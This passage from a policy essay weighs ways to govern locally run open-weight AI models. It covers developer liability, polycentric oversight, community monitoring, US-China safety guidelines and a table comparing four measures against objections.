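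A safe harbour is also worth little to a developer who is unlikely to be sued. Someone injured by an intruder who used an altered open-weight model already has a difficult case against the original developer. Hendrycks and colleagues would change this by presuming that developers are partly responsible when somebody uses their AI to cause major harm, such as by making a weapon of mass destruction. The two ideas could be combined, so that developers would be partly liable by default but protected if they took the required precautions. But if those precautions included being able to withdraw a model, no open-weight developer could qualify for protection.

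Sokhansanj would divide oversight among many bodies, an arrangement called polycentric governance. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and others developed the idea for problems such as climate change, where no single authority can control everyone whose actions matter. For local AI, the bodies could include national regulators, standards organisations, professional associations, labour unions and download sites such as Hugging Face. A medical association could set rules for local models in clinics, and a download site could watch for dangerous projects. If a rule worked well in one place, others could copy it.

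Community monitoring suits local AI because much of the activity around it is public even when its use is private. Developers post code, report errors and share modified models on open sites, so a community could notice a dangerous project early. Sokhansanj wants developers and users to do the monitoring themselves, since they might see outside monitoring as an attack on open development. But people who want to keep a project secret can stay off those sites.

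Having many overseers makes it harder for one of them to control everything, but Sokhansanj acknowledges that coordination is expensive, enforcement may be uneven and companies may capture some of the overseers. People can also choose the weakest rules available, so a download site with strict rules does little good if another site accepts whatever it removes.

In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan proposes that the United States and China adopt common safety guidelines so that terrorists can't turn to the less careful country's models. He also proposes that the two governments share information about people who try to misuse AI, and set up a hotline in case an attacker frames one country for an attack on the other. In the same collection, Michael O'Hanlon warns that AI and biology are harder to inspect than nuclear weapons because computers and laboratories don't need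 large, distinctive buildings.

Common guidelines for Chinese and American companies could affect which open-weight models they publish. Sharing information about misuse would help less with models that run locally, because companies usually learn of misuse from their own servers. A hotline would be useful whichever model an attacker used.

### How the four approaches fare against the objections

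The objections to central control apply much more to some of these measures than to others. They are strongest against controls in home computers and weakest against resilience, though resilience can't always be ready in time.

| Measure | Is it too late, or unenforceable? | Is it paternalistic? | Does it give gatekeepers power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Too late for published models; useful for new ones if their developers are within reach | Not if the tests cover only dangers to others, but honest users may lose a model that fails | Yes, because somebody sets the thresholds; narrow, public criteria limit this |
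| Controls in chips | Mostly unenforceable at home, where old cards keep working and one bypass can spread to everyone | Not if the aim is to protect others, but it restricts innocent owners in their own homes | Yes, more than any other measure, if an outside body can disable private machines |
| Resilience | No for models already public, but the slowest defences may not be ready in time | No; people keep their models, though some buyers of sensitive materials face checks | Little, because many organisations share the work |
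| Rules on use and shared oversight | Partly; the law reaches home users, but the police may not find them | Not if the rules cover only harm to others | Some, if large companies dominate the bodies that set standards |
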